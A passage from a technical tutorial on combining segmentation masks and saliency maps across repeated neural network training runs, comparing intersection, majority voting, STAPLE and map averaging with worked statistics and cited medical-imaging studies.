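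Most of these losses occur at the edges of objects, where runs differ most. Suppose every run marks a round object as a disc with the correct centre, but the radius varies between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one pixel. The intersection is then the smallest disc. If the average radius is 20 pixels, the smallest of five discs has on average about 89% of the usual area, and the smallest of ten about 85%. If the average radius is 5 pixels, the figures are roughly 60% and just under half. Small and thin objects therefore lose the largest share of their area.

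### What happens as runs are added

Each additional run either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged. If one researcher intersects five runs and another intersects ten, the second will usually get a smaller region even if both use the same training procedure. Sizes of intersections are comparable only when the number of runs, K, is the same.

As the number of runs grows, the intersection shrinks to the pixels with q_p = 1, and there may be none. If training occasionally produces a network that outputs blank masks, q_p is below 1 everywhere, and a single blank mask empties the intersection. *A post-processing method to improve the white matter hyperintensity segmentation accuracy* (2018) warns that U-Nets can end up in abnormal solutions because of random starting weights. If 2% of runs fail this way, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% with five runs and 18% with ten.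 Researchers can discard failed runs, but they should choose the criterion, such as a minimum validation score, before they look at the combined mask.

Intersecting masks does not remove an error that every run makes, because its q is near 1. In *Repeatability of two semi-automatic artificial intelligence approaches for tumor segmentation in PET*, Pfaehler, Mesotten and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network and a texture-based classifier on lung cancer scans. PET scans show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and the heart, like a tumour, can take up a lot of it. When a tumour lay close to the heart, both programs also marked the heart, and intersecting their masks would have kept the heart tissue that both had marked. Networks that differ only in their seed are more alike than these two programs, so they are likely to share at least as many errors.

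### Union, majority and intersection as one rule

The vote share of a pixel is the fraction of runs that mark it:

V(p) = (M_1(p) + … + M_K(p)) / K

A combined mask keeps the pixels whose vote share reaches a cut-off t. The intersection uses t = 1, a majority vote requires more than half of the votes, and the union uses t = 1/K, which keeps every pixel that any run marks. The table gives each rule's probability of keeping a pixel when K = 5.

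| Probability that one run marks the pixel | Union (1 of 5) | Majority (3 of 5) | 4 of 5 | Intersection (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | >0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

A majority vote keeps a pixel with q = 0.9 in 99% of cases and still removes almost all stray pixels. The intersection removes only slightly more stray pixels (bottom of the table) and loses many more of the pixels with high q (top of the table). A majority vote also tolerates one blank mask, because three of the other four runs are enough to keep a pixel.

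As runs are added, the vote share of each pixel settles at q_p. A fixed cut-off such as 0.7 therefore approaches a stable mask, which contains the pixels that more than 70% of all possible runs would mark. Requiring a fixed number of votes does not give this kind of stable mask. *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (2026), which segments muscles and bones by combining several passes of one model, uses the union because a majority vote eroded boundaries and cut away thin structures. It also argues that a fixed count makes results with different numbers of passes easier to compare, since the share needed for a majority varies (two of three, two of four, three of five). But the union also changes with the number of runs, since a stray pixel with q = 0.05 has a 23% chance of entering the union of five runs and a 40% chance with ten.

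### Does a stricter vote repeat better?

For many pixels, intersecting the masks from several runs gives a less repeatable result than using a single run. Suppose two laboratories use the same training procedure, and consider a pixel that 90% of runs would mark (q = 0.9). If each laboratory trains one network, their masks differ at this pixel with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If each takes a majority vote over five networks, the probability falls to 2%. If each intersects five networks, it rises to 48%, because the pixel survives the intersection only about 59% of the time. Intersecting five runs is less repeatable than a single run for any pixel that more than about three quarters of runs would mark, and more repeatable for pixels that fewer runs would mark.

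Pfaehler and colleagues compared two voting rules on PET scans of ten lung cancer patients, each scanned on two consecutive days. The lenient rule included a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) if at least two of four methods marked it, and the strict rule required at least three. They excluded two of the 28 tumours because the neural network had missed them. For each remaining tumour, they divided the difference between the two measured volumes by their average. The mean difference was 14.1% under the lenient rule and 28.1% under the strict one, but the differences between the methods were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The volumes differed by more than 10% for 12 tumours under the lenient rule and 13 under the strict one, so a few very large discrepancies must account for most of the gap between the means.

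The four masks in this study came from thresholds on tracer uptake, not from networks trained with different seeds. Two thresholds were fixed levels of uptake (2.5 and 4), and two were percentages of the tumour's maximum (41%, and 50% with a background correction). Because each mask contains everything above some level, the masks should be nested, so a vote that requires two masks to agree returns the second-largest, and one that requires three returns the third-largest. In tumours with high uptake, the third-largest is probably the 41% mask. Used alone, the 41% threshold had the same mean difference as the strict vote (28.1%) and almost the same standard deviation. That threshold depends on the single voxel with the highest uptake, which is sensitive to noise. The strict vote may therefore have done worse because of the threshold it selected, so the result is weak evidence about votes over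 separately trained networks.

Kolinger, Vállez García and colleagues (2019), in *Repeatability of [18F]FDG PET/CT total metabolic active tumour volume*, also preferred the two-of-four vote. The strict vote was more repeatable in their study than in the later one. Pfaehler and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the 2019 study measured each patient's total tumour volume, where a discrepancy in one small tumour matters less.

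### Choosing the cut-off from the costs of errors

The best cut-off depends on what the mask is for. Let c_F be the cost of marking a pixel that does not belong to the object, and c_M the cost of missing one that does. If a pixel belongs to the object with probability π, marking it has an expected cost of (1 − π)c_F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of πc_M. Marking is cheaper when

π > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

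If a false pixel and a missed pixel are equally bad, the mask should include a pixel only when π, its probability of belonging to the object, exceeds 0.5. If a false pixel is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold rises to 0.9.

If the vote share equalled this probability, a pixel with one dissenting vote would have π = (K − 1)/K, and requiring unanimity would be justified only if c_F/c_M were greater than K − 1. With five runs, a false pixel would have to be more than four times as harmful as a missed one, and with ten runs, more than nine times. Using the intersection whatever the number of runs therefore amounts to assuming that false pixels become more harmful with every added run, although the harm they do in the application stays the same.

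The vote share is not the same as π, since runs share errors. A researcher can estimate π from validation images with reference outlines by calculating, for each number of votes, the fraction of pixels that lie inside the reference. Suppose a pixel should be marked only if π is above 0.9. If pixels with four of five votes are correct 70% of the time and those with five votes 95% of the time, the intersection is the right choice. If pixels with four votes are correct 93% of the time, the intersection discards pixels worth keeping. If even pixels with five votes are correct only 85% of the time, no cut-off is strict enough, and the researcher should not use the networks to mark anything.

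A cut-off of 1 makes most sense when missed pixels do almost no harm. For example, taking a tissue sample from a large region requires only a few reliable spots, so the mask can leave out most of the region. This cut-off is unsuitable for planning radiotherapy, because missed tumour tissue may go untreated.

Many studies choose the rule with the highest Dice score, which implies a cut-off on the probability that a pixel belongs to the object. Adding a pixel with probability π to a mask adds 2π to the expected numerator of the Dice score and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score if π is greater than approximately half the current Dice. Since Dice cannot exceed 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5, and it is lower for objects that the networks segment poorly. The intersection would therefore never be the best rule for Dice if vote shares were accurate probabilities. *UnionCE* (2026) likewise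 notes that picking the most probable class for each pixel, as is usual, is not the best decision for Dice, and chooses its threshold adaptively.

### Strict and lenient votes over networks

*Spatial Atlas-Informed Loss Ensembles for Whole-Body PSMA PET/CT Metastasis Segmentation* (Chau, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared all three rules on scans of men with prostate cancer. It used three copies of nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network that configures itself for each dataset. The copies had the same seed, so their disagreements do not come from the seed. They differed in how strongly training penalised errors in different parts of the body. The table shows the results for 84 validation patients. Changes are in cubic centimetres per patient, relative to one ordinary nnU-Net with a Dice score of 0.519. They count only lesions missed entirely and marked regions that touch no lesion.

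| Rule | Dice | Change in missed volume | Change in false volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.506 | −4.2 | +12.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.531 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| 3 of 3 (intersection) | 0.535 | +1.3 | −5.9 |

Requiring three votes instead of two removed 4.5 cm³ of false volume and added 3.5 cm³ of missed volume, so the intersection would be the better choice even if both errors were equally serious. If vote shares were accurate probabilities, the intersection would be better only if a false voxel were more than twice as serious as a missed one. The intersection also had the highest Dice score, though it led the two-of-three vote by only 0.004. Both results suggest that regions with two of three votes belonged to a lesion far less than two thirds of the time.

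Chau and colleagues nevertheless chose the two-of-three vote, because it was the only rule that increased Dice and reduced both kinds of error. They argue that a doctor can usually dismiss a false mark but may overlook a lesion the program does not mark. On new patients, however, the rule increased false volume compared with the ordinary network, by 2.3 cm³ per patient in the test set from the same collection and by 18.2 cm³ in a collection from elsewhere. A cut-off that balances the errors well on one set of images may therefore not do so on another.

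The networks can also vote on whole regions. The union of their masks is split into connected pieces, and a piece is kept if enough networks mark any part of it. Each surviving piece keeps its full outline from the union, which avoids eroding the edges but also keeps large outlines that only one network drew. When all three networks had to mark part of a piece, false volume was 4.6 cm³ above the ordinary network's, whereas with the voxel-by-voxel intersection it was 5.9 cm³ below.

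A strict rule does not always make the remaining pixels more reliable. *Bayesian SegNet for Semantic Segmentation with Improved Interpretation of Microstructural Evolution* (2025) sampled repeated predictions from one network and applied a 95% certainty threshold. On images of irradiated pellets, precision (the share of marked pixels that are correct) rose from 71.8% to 97.2%, while recall (the share of the object that the mask covers) fell from 71.6% to 47.2%. On images of unirradiated material, both fell, precision from 83.7% to 78.9% and recall from 86.7% to 55.2%. Precision falls only if the stricter rule removes a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones, so the network must have repeated some of its errors more consistently than its correct answers. Repeated samples from one network probably share more errors than separate training runs do, but precision can also fall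 with separate runs.

### Averaging probabilities before thresholding

A researcher can average the networks' probabilities at each pixel and apply the threshold once, instead of voting on finished masks. *A post-processing method to improve the white matter hyperintensity segmentation accuracy* gives an example in which the two methods produce different results. Three U-Nets with different starting weights give a pixel the probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the three masks contain the pixel, so a majority vote keeps it. The average is 0.47, so averaging removes it. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority vote removes the pixel and averaging keeps it.

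The relation between the rules becomes clearer if the probabilities at each pixel are put in order. The intersection marks a pixel when the lowest probability passes the threshold, and the union marks it when the highest does. For an odd number of runs, the majority vote depends on the median. Averaging replaces the median with the mean, so it takes into account how confident each network is, but one very confident network can outweigh two that mildly disagree. (The same ordering of scores gives low quantiles of saliency maps, a softer kind of intersection.)

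In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three nnU-Nets with different seeds on the same brain tumour scans and averaged their probabilities. On 271 other patients, the average had a slightly higher Dice score than a single network, by 0.003 for the whole tumour, 0.004 for its core and 0.007 for the part that takes up contrast agent. A measure of large boundary errors improved from 13.6 to 12.1 mm for the contrast-enhancing part but worsened from 3.1 to 4.3 mm for the core. Shet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that averaging reduces distant outliers but blurs boundaries that were already correct.

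The clearest gain was in calibration (how closely the predicted probabilities match the frequency of correct answers). The average error in the probabilities fell from 0.069–0.075 to 0.059–0.065. The averaged probabilities were still too confident, so a cut-off derived from costs would again need checking against validation images.

Averaging and majority voting seem to perform about equally well. In *The impact of training dataset size and ensemble inference strategies*, Henderson, van Herk and Vasquez Osorio (2023) combined five cross-validation networks that outline healthy organs in CT scans of the head and neck. They repeated the experiment with seven training set sizes and awarded points for statistically significant improvements over the best single network. Averaging probabilities and majority voting both scored 205. Adding up the networks' raw outputs before converting them to probabilities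 scored 201.

### Weighting masks by reliability

All the rules so far treat the runs equally. *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) presents an algorithm that gives more weight to masks that appear more reliable. STAPLE was developed to combine outlines by several people or programs. It describes each mask k by its sensitivity s_k, the probability that it marks a true object pixel, and its specificity u_k, the probability that it leaves a background pixel blank. From initial guesses for these numbers, it computes the probability that each pixel belongs to the object. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each mask's sensitivity and specificity, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

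If f is the expected share of object pixels in the image, the log-odds that pixel p belongs to the object are

ln(f/(1 − f)) + Σ_k [M_k(p) ln(s_k/(1 − u_k)) + (1 − M_k(p)) ln((1 − s_k)/u_k)]

STAPLE gives a large weight to a vote from a mask with few false marks (u_k close to 1). But runs of one training procedure should be about equally reliable, as the retrained brain-scan networks of Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues were. If every mask has the same sensitivity and specificity, the sum depends only on how many runs mark the pixel, so STAPLE amounts to applying a cut-off to the share of runs that mark it.

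That cut-off is often well below one half. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.999 and an object that covers 1% of the image, it is 0.35 for 5 runs and 0.27 for 30. Each run marks a background pixel only once in a thousand cases, so two votes out of five are strong evidence for the object under this model. But the model assumes that all background pixels are equally easy to classify. If nearly every run wrongly marks the same patch of background, STAPLE assigns that patch a probability close to 1 of belonging to the object.

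Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, prove that STAPLE approaches a cut-off on the fraction of masks that include each voxel when there are many masks or when all masks agree on large areas of the image. They confirmed this on outlines of ten brain structures, transferred from the scans of other people. The original version of STAPLE gave nearly the same result as a cut-off of 0.30 with 5 masks, 0.17 with 15 and 0.14 with 37. Adding masks therefore moves STAPLE towards the union, whereas it makes the intersection stricter. Leaving out the voxels on which all masks agree kept the cut-off between 0.41 and 0.46, but with five masks this version failed to find the best solution of its own model in 55% of cases.

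The low cut-off may explain why STAPLE came last in the comparison by Henderson and colleagues, with 146 points. Its outlines were too large by 1.55 cm³ on average, compared with 0.11 cm³ for majority voting. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) found a much larger gap on simulated masks of small objects. Majority voting had a Dice score of 0.84 and STAPLE 0.28 with five masks and an object covering about 5% of the image. STAPLE may have marked too much, since a mask that contained the whole object and about a quarter of the background would also score 0.28. This is at least as plausible as the paper's explanation, which is that STAPLE gradually loses the object. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the simulation flipped pixels at random all over the image. A low cut-off handles such errors badly, but trained networks rarely make them.

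Some researchers still prefer STAPLE. *Esophagus Segmentation in CT Images via Spatial Attention Network and STAPLE Algorithm* uses it to combine four cross-validation networks and cites earlier work in which STAPLE did better than majority voting. Such networks learn from different data and may differ more in quality than runs with different seeds, so weighting them by reliability may help more. For up to ten masks, He recommends majority voting as the default, particularly for small structures.

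## Averaging saliency maps

With saliency maps, researchers can take the mean of the scores instead of counting votes. The average map of K runs is

A(p) = (S_1(p) + … + S_K(p)) / K

Averaging saliency maps requires no threshold, but the meaning of the average depends on the attribution method and on any processing of the maps beforehand, such as rescaling them or dropping their signs.

### How averaging reduces noise

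For a given image, let μ(p) and σ²(p) be the mean and variance of pixel p's score over all the runs that the training procedure could produce. The expected value of A(p) is μ(p). Because the runs are independent, the sum of K scores has variance Kσ²(p), and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K²:

Var[A(p)] = Kσ²(p) / K² = σ²(p) / K

The standard deviation therefore falls by a factor of √K while the signal stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) grows by √K. Woerl and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 times for 30 networks and 7 times for 50, and write that this raises all their ratios well above 1. That is too optimistic for the noisiest case, SHAP maps from VGG19 on CIFAR-10. These maps have a measured single-run SNR of 0.252, but the same measurement would give 0.18 for pure noise. Averaging 30 maps would raise the uncorrected SNR to 1.4, but after correcting for this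 noise it is about 1, meaning there is as much noise as signal.

Each additional run reduces the noise less than the one before. Averaging four runs halves the noise of a single run, but halving the noise of a 30-run average takes 120 runs.

The formula also requires independent runs. If the scores from any two maps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), which never falls below ρσ²(p). If ten checkpoints of one run gave maps with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them would reduce the variance by only 18%, compared with 90% for ten independent runs. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, use the same formula for the variance of an ensemble's averaged predictions.

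### What the average approaches

As the number of runs grows, A(p) converges to μ(p), the mean map of the training procedure. Averaging ten runs and averaging fifty both estimate this map, but fifty runs give a more precise estimate. Intersecting fifty masks, however, targets a smaller region than intersecting ten.

Average maps get fainter at first as runs are added. The expected value of ‖A‖² is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²/K, so noise makes a single run's map larger. For ResNet18's input gradients on Imagenette, a single map is about twice as large as the mean map. An average of 10 runs is still about 15% larger than the mean map, and an average of 30 is about 5% larger. Plots by Woerl and colleagues show this drop, followed by a levelling off after a fairly small number of networks. On a shared colour scale, an average of three runs may therefore look more pronounced than an average of thirty, although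 it contains more noise.

The mean map still depends on the architecture, the settings and the training data, all of which Woerl and colleagues hold fixed. Suppose that at some pixel the variance between runs on the same data is 4, and the variance between the mean maps of different datasets is 1. The average of K runs on one dataset then has a variance of 1 + 4/K. This is 5 for a single run and 1.13 for 30 runs, and it never falls below 1. After 30 runs, almost 90% of the variance comes from the choice of data, so more runs would hardly help. Two groups using different datasets could therefore get different average maps, even if each group's map is very repeatable.

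### Which network the average map explains

For some attribution methods, the average map is exactly the map of the network whose output is the average of the K outputs. Let F_k be the output of network k for the chosen class, and let F̄ = (F_1 + … + F_K)/K. Let T[F] be the map that an attribution method produces for a function F at the given image. The method is linear if T[aF + bG] = aT[F] + bT[G] for any functions F and G and any numbers a and b.

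Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, state the result as a lemma. If T is linear and does not itself depend on the networks' weights, the map of the mean network equals the mean of the maps. The proof takes one line:

T[F̄] = T[(F_1 + … + F_K)/K] = (T[F_1] + … + T[F_K])/K = A

Signed input gradients meet the condition because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated Gradients also integrates the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by x(p) − x′(p). Both steps are linear, and neither depends on the weights if all networks share a baseline. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist, so Bykov and colleagues prove the result for almost every image. Their theorem also covers the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the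 layers. For ReLU networks, this form equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that methods that integrate gradients along paths other than a straight line are also linear. The path must be the same for every network, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists some newer methods with adaptive paths, and the lemma no longer applies if the path adapts to each network separately. Occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how much the output falls, meets the lemma's condition because it only subtracts one output from another.

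The lemma also saves memory, because a researcher can compute the maps one at a time and keep only a running total. Differentiating the averaged network directly requires holding all K networks and their intermediate results in memory at once. The lemma also gives the average map a clear meaning, even where it resembles no single run's map, because F̄ is a working classifier that researchers can evaluate and test.

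*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that the equality fails for LIME and for versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling. SHAP fails only because of the sampling, since the exact scores it approximates are linear in the network's output. LIME often also selects a few features and sets the rest to zero, which is not a linear step. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), DeepLIFT and most forms of LRP depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes, so the averaged network may have more than one map.

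### Grad-CAM and averaged probabilities

Grad-CAM fails the condition because its last step sets negative totals to zero. Suppose that before this step, one network has a total of +3 in some cell and another has −2. The average of their finished Grad-CAM maps in that cell is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The two networks can also be treated as one large network with two branches and an averaged output, whose Grad-CAM score is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The average of the finished maps is never lower than the combined network's map, and it is higher wherever some totals are positive and others negative. Averaging the totals before removing negative values makes the two maps equal.

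Averaging probabilities instead of raw outputs causes a less visible mismatch. Deep ensembles usually average their members' probabilities, while researchers usually compute saliency maps from the raw outputs, before the softmax function converts them to probabilities. Woerl and colleagues give the relation between the two. If z_i is the raw output for class i and P_i its probability, then

∇P_i = P_i × (∇z_i − Σ_j P_j ∇z_j)

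With two classes this becomes ∇P_1 = P_1(1 − P_1) × ∇(z_1 − z_2). The factor P_1(1 − P_1) is 0.0099 for a network that gives the class a probability of 0.99, and 0.24 for one that gives it 0.6. The second network therefore has about 24 times the weight of the first in the gradient of the averaged probability. The mean of the raw-output maps weights both networks equally, so it describes a different ensemble, one that averages raw outputs instead of probabilities.

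To explain an ensemble that averages probabilities, one has to compute each member's map from its probability. Woerl and colleagues use raw outputs instead because the gradient of a probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. However, adding the same function of the image to the raw outputs of all classes alters every gradient map while leaving every probability unchanged. Subtracting the mean output over all classes before computing the map removes this source of variation.

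When a method is not linear, researchers must choose between averaging the maps and explaining the averaged network. Paillard and colleagues compared these options for LOCO, which measures how much a model's loss rises when the model is retrained without one feature, and for SAGE, which averages such changes over many sets of features. If two models err by +1 and −1 on an example, each has a squared error of 1, but their average has an error of 0. Averaging the models first therefore removes these errors, which would still affect an average of the two models' importance scores. On three synthetic datasets with 20 features, the averaged model's importance scores were closer to the true values than the average of the individual models' scores.

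For Integrated Gradients, Paillard and colleagues prove that the order of averaging and explaining makes no difference. Their results favour explaining the averaged network if the aim is to learn about the phenomenon, but they only partly carry over to saliency maps, because LOCO and SAGE measure a feature's effect on the loss over a whole dataset, not on the output for one image.

### Keeping or dropping signs

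The usual input-gradient heatmap takes the size of each derivative and then the maximum over the colour channels. Neither step is linear, and doing them before averaging can reverse the result. Suppose that two runs give these scores for a chest X-ray:

| Pixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean of signed scores | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lung | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| At the shoulder | +0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

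The lung pixel is eight times as important as the shoulder pixel if we average the signed scores, but less than half as important if we average their absolute values. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. If these are Integrated Gradients scores, the signed mean shows whether a pixel raises or lowers the networks' average output compared with the baseline. The mean of absolute values shows how strongly individual networks respond to the pixel, in either direction.

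More runs do not remove this difference, because the mean of absolute values converges to a value that includes the noise as K grows. If a pixel's score is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of its absolute values approaches 0.80, while a pixel that scores close to 0.5 in every run gets about 0.5. In maps with a low signal-to-noise ratio, taking absolute values first therefore highlights many pixels simply because their scores vary between runs.

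Signed averaging can also hide features that the networks do use. The sign of an input gradient shows whether a brighter pixel would raise the class score, and along an edge in the image the signs often alternate. If two networks use the same edge but their patterns are shifted by one pixel, positive and negative scores cancel and the edge disappears from the average. The mean of absolute values would keep it. A good compromise is to show the signed mean together with the standard deviation at each pixel. In the example, the shoulder pixel would then have a mean near zero and a very large standard deviation, so the reader could see that the networks respond to it in opposite ways. If the heatmap must be unsigned, taking absolute values after averaging still lets the noise cancel.

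### Rescaling the maps

Maps from different runs can differ in overall magnitude for reasons unrelated to the image. For example, doubling all of a network's raw outputs doubles its gradient map without changing its predicted labels. A network with large outputs therefore counts for more in a plain average. Researchers can give every run the same weight by dividing each map by a measure of its magnitude before averaging.

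Once the maps are rescaled, their average no longer explains the averaged network. It is instead the map of (F_1/m_1 + … + F_K/m_K)/K, where m_k is the size of map k and is held constant. These sizes vary from image to image, so the weights of the networks do too. A network that detects almost no evidence for the class has a small map, and rescaling gives the noise in that map as much weight as the other maps.

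If m_k is the map's maximum, one extreme pixel can shrink all the other scores. Suppose two runs produce maps that are identical except at one pixel, which scores 10 in the first map, and the second map's maximum is 1. After rescaling, the rest of the first map counts only a tenth as much as the second. Setting m_k to the square root of the sum of squared scores is usually less sensitive to a single pixel.

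Min–max scaling, which moves the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, can also change the score of a pixel with no importance. Such a pixel gets 0.5 in a map that runs from −1 to 1 but stays at 0 in a map that runs from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues use this kind of scaling only for display. Bykov and colleagues scale positive scores to the range from 0 to 1 and negative scores to the range from −1 to 0. This keeps zero in place but can exaggerate weak negative scores. For example, if a map's extremes are +10 and −1, they become +1 and −1, so they look equally strong.

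In another step, Bykov and colleagues divide the positive scores in all maps by the largest score in any of them. Because every map has the same divisor, this preserves the relative sizes of scores across runs. Rescaling the finished average is also harmless, since it changes only the units.

If a hospital wants to explain an ensemble that it uses, the maps should keep their original scale, because differences in scale are part of how the ensemble works. If the networks are only a tool for studying a disease, it is reasonable to rescale the maps so that every run has the same weight, and comparing the results with and without rescaling shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

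### Explaining the same class from the same baseline

Every map in the average has to explain the same class. Different runs sometimes predict different classes for the same image, and if each map explains its own network's prediction, the average mixes reasons for "cat" with reasons for "dog". With two classes, the maps can cancel almost completely. Suppose two nearly identical networks place the image on opposite sides of the decision boundary. If each map explains the predicted class's score minus the other class's score, one map is roughly the negative of the other, and their average is close to zero everywhere.

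Chen and colleagues compute saliency maps for the true class in their experiments, while *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) uses the class that most of the networks predict. The true class suits research on labelled images, but it is unknown for a new patient, so the ensemble's prediction is the natural choice there.

Methods with a baseline also need the same baseline in every run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several common ones, including an all-zero input, the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random samples from the training set. If the baseline uses random samples, every network should get the same samples. Otherwise the maps will differ partly because of the baselines, and a researcher may mistake this for a difference between networks.

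### How many runs are enough

Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for the worst pixel in the map. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of K independent scores at one pixel misses its mean by more than t with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Kt²). With N pixels, the probability that any of them misses by more than t is at most N times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for t shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every pixel satisfies

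|A(p) − μ(p)| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / (2K))

A map of 224 × 224 pixels has N = 50,176. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 30 runs guarantee only that no pixel is off by more than 0.49, about half the scale. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 730 runs. For the signals of 640 time points that Chen and colleagues classify, five networks give a limit of 1.01, which is larger than the whole range and so guarantees nothing.

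The bound is loose partly because it covers so many pixels, but even for one pixel chosen in advance, the limit with 30 runs is 0.25. The main reason is that the bound uses only the range of the scores, so it has to hold even for a pixel that scores 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. Such a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5, and most pixels vary far less. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.05/√30, or 0.009. If the errors are roughly normal, 95% of the pixel averages are then within 0.018 of their true means, and the largest error among the 50,176 pixels is probably no more than about 0.045.

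The paper's formula has a second term for cases where the available models come from a different distribution than the one of interest. For example, if a researcher uses dropout samples in place of separate training runs, drawing more samples does not shrink this term.

A small error can still matter if the scores are small, so estimating how much of the map would repeat in a second average is often more useful. Two independent averages of K runs share a fraction K·SNR²/(1 + K·SNR²) of their content, where SNR is the single-run signal-to-noise ratio. The table applies this formula to ResNet18 on Imagenette, with the measured ratios corrected for the upward bias from using only 30 networks.

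| Attribution method | Runs for 80% shared content | Runs for 90% shared content |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 35 | 78 |
| Input gradients | 13 | 29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 20 |
| LIME | 4 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 3 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1 | 2 |

Thirty runs are therefore about right for input gradients and more than enough for Integrated Gradients, at least for this network and dataset. The Grad-CAM figures are probably too low, since the maps are similar partly just because their scores are never negative. For another network, a researcher can split the runs in half, average each half and compare the two averages. If the halves of a 30-run average highlight different regions, 15 runs are clearly too few, and 30 may also be too few.

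### Averaging in published studies

Chen and colleagues tested averaging on simulated electrical signals, where the location of each disturbance is known. They computed occlusion maps for five networks with different seeds and compared the highest-scoring time points with the disturbed ones. For the seven types of disturbance that were hard to locate, the average map had an IoU of 0.299, compared with 0.257 for a single network. IoU rose in all five test sets, but not for every type of disturbance. It rose most for swells (from 0.618 to 0.773) and fell for oscillating transients (from 0.654 to 0.601). The share of the total score inside the disturbed region also fell, from 17% to 15%, so the average map's highest scores matched the disturbances better, but its scores were more spread out overall. The study compared only one ensemble with one network, so it doesn't show how much the gain would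 vary with other seeds.

In medical research, the maps being averaged often differ in more than training randomness. In *Adding the third dimension*, Kaestner, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish the brain scans of 589 people with temporal lobe epilepsy from those of 589 healthy people. They used five-fold cross-validation, computed gradient maps for the fifth of the participants left out of each network's training, averaged the maps over the five folds, and repeated the procedure ten times. The maps emphasised the inner and lower temporal lobe, the cerebellum and structures deep in the middle of the brain.

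The maps in each average therefore come from different people and from networks trained on different data. Averaging reduces several kinds of variation, and the averaged map describes the group rather than any one patient. The ten repetitions give some idea of how stable the map is, but they all draw on the same 1,178 scans, so they cannot show how much it would change with new participants.

*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* chooses among four kinds of network for identifying autism by how repeatable their SmoothGrad maps are across training sets, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio. It then reads the important features from the average map of the network with the highest ratio. Averaging takes fewer runs when the maps are more consistent, but a high ratio doesn't show that the features are the right ones, because a network that relied on the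 same misleading feature every time would also score well.

*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* uses an average saliency map as a substitute for the truth, because it had no reference for which positions in real DNA sequences matter. For each basic design, it trained 50 networks, using ten different numbers of first-layer filters and five random starts for each. It averaged their saliency maps and scored individual maps by their distance from this average. Varying the number of filters also reduces the influence of that choice on the average. Distance from the average is a reasonable measure of training noise, but it cannot detect errors that all 50 networks share, and a map that corrected such an error would get a worse score.

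Averaged gradients can also generate images. Woerl and colleagues altered an image step by step to raise its score for a class such as "golf ball" or "church", using the mean gradient of 20 networks at each step. By the lemma, this is the same as raising the output of the averaged network. The results were often cleaner than images made from a single network and seemed to show more features typical of the class.

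## When runs agree on the answer but not on the reasons

Ten networks can all classify a photograph as a church for different reasons, and their gradient maps can be very different. The label depends only on which side of a decision boundary the image lies, while a gradient map depends on how the output changes around the image.

### Same labels, different gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can agree on every label and still have unrelated gradients over most of the input space away from the decision boundary. Their theorem covers a classifier that computes a number h(x) and gives the label +1 if the number is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let g be any continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded function of the input, even one that has nothing to do with the task. Then for any distance ε > 0 there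 is a function ĥ that gives every input the same label as h, but whose gradient equals the gradient of g at every input more than ε/2 from the decision boundary. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so requiring g to be bounded excludes very little.

The proof constructs ĥ from g. The decision boundary divides the inputs into regions that each have a single label. In each region, the construction shifts g up or down by a constant until it has the right sign:

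- where the label is +1, ĥ(x) = g(x) − inf g + c
- where the label is −1, ĥ(x) = g(x) − sup g − c

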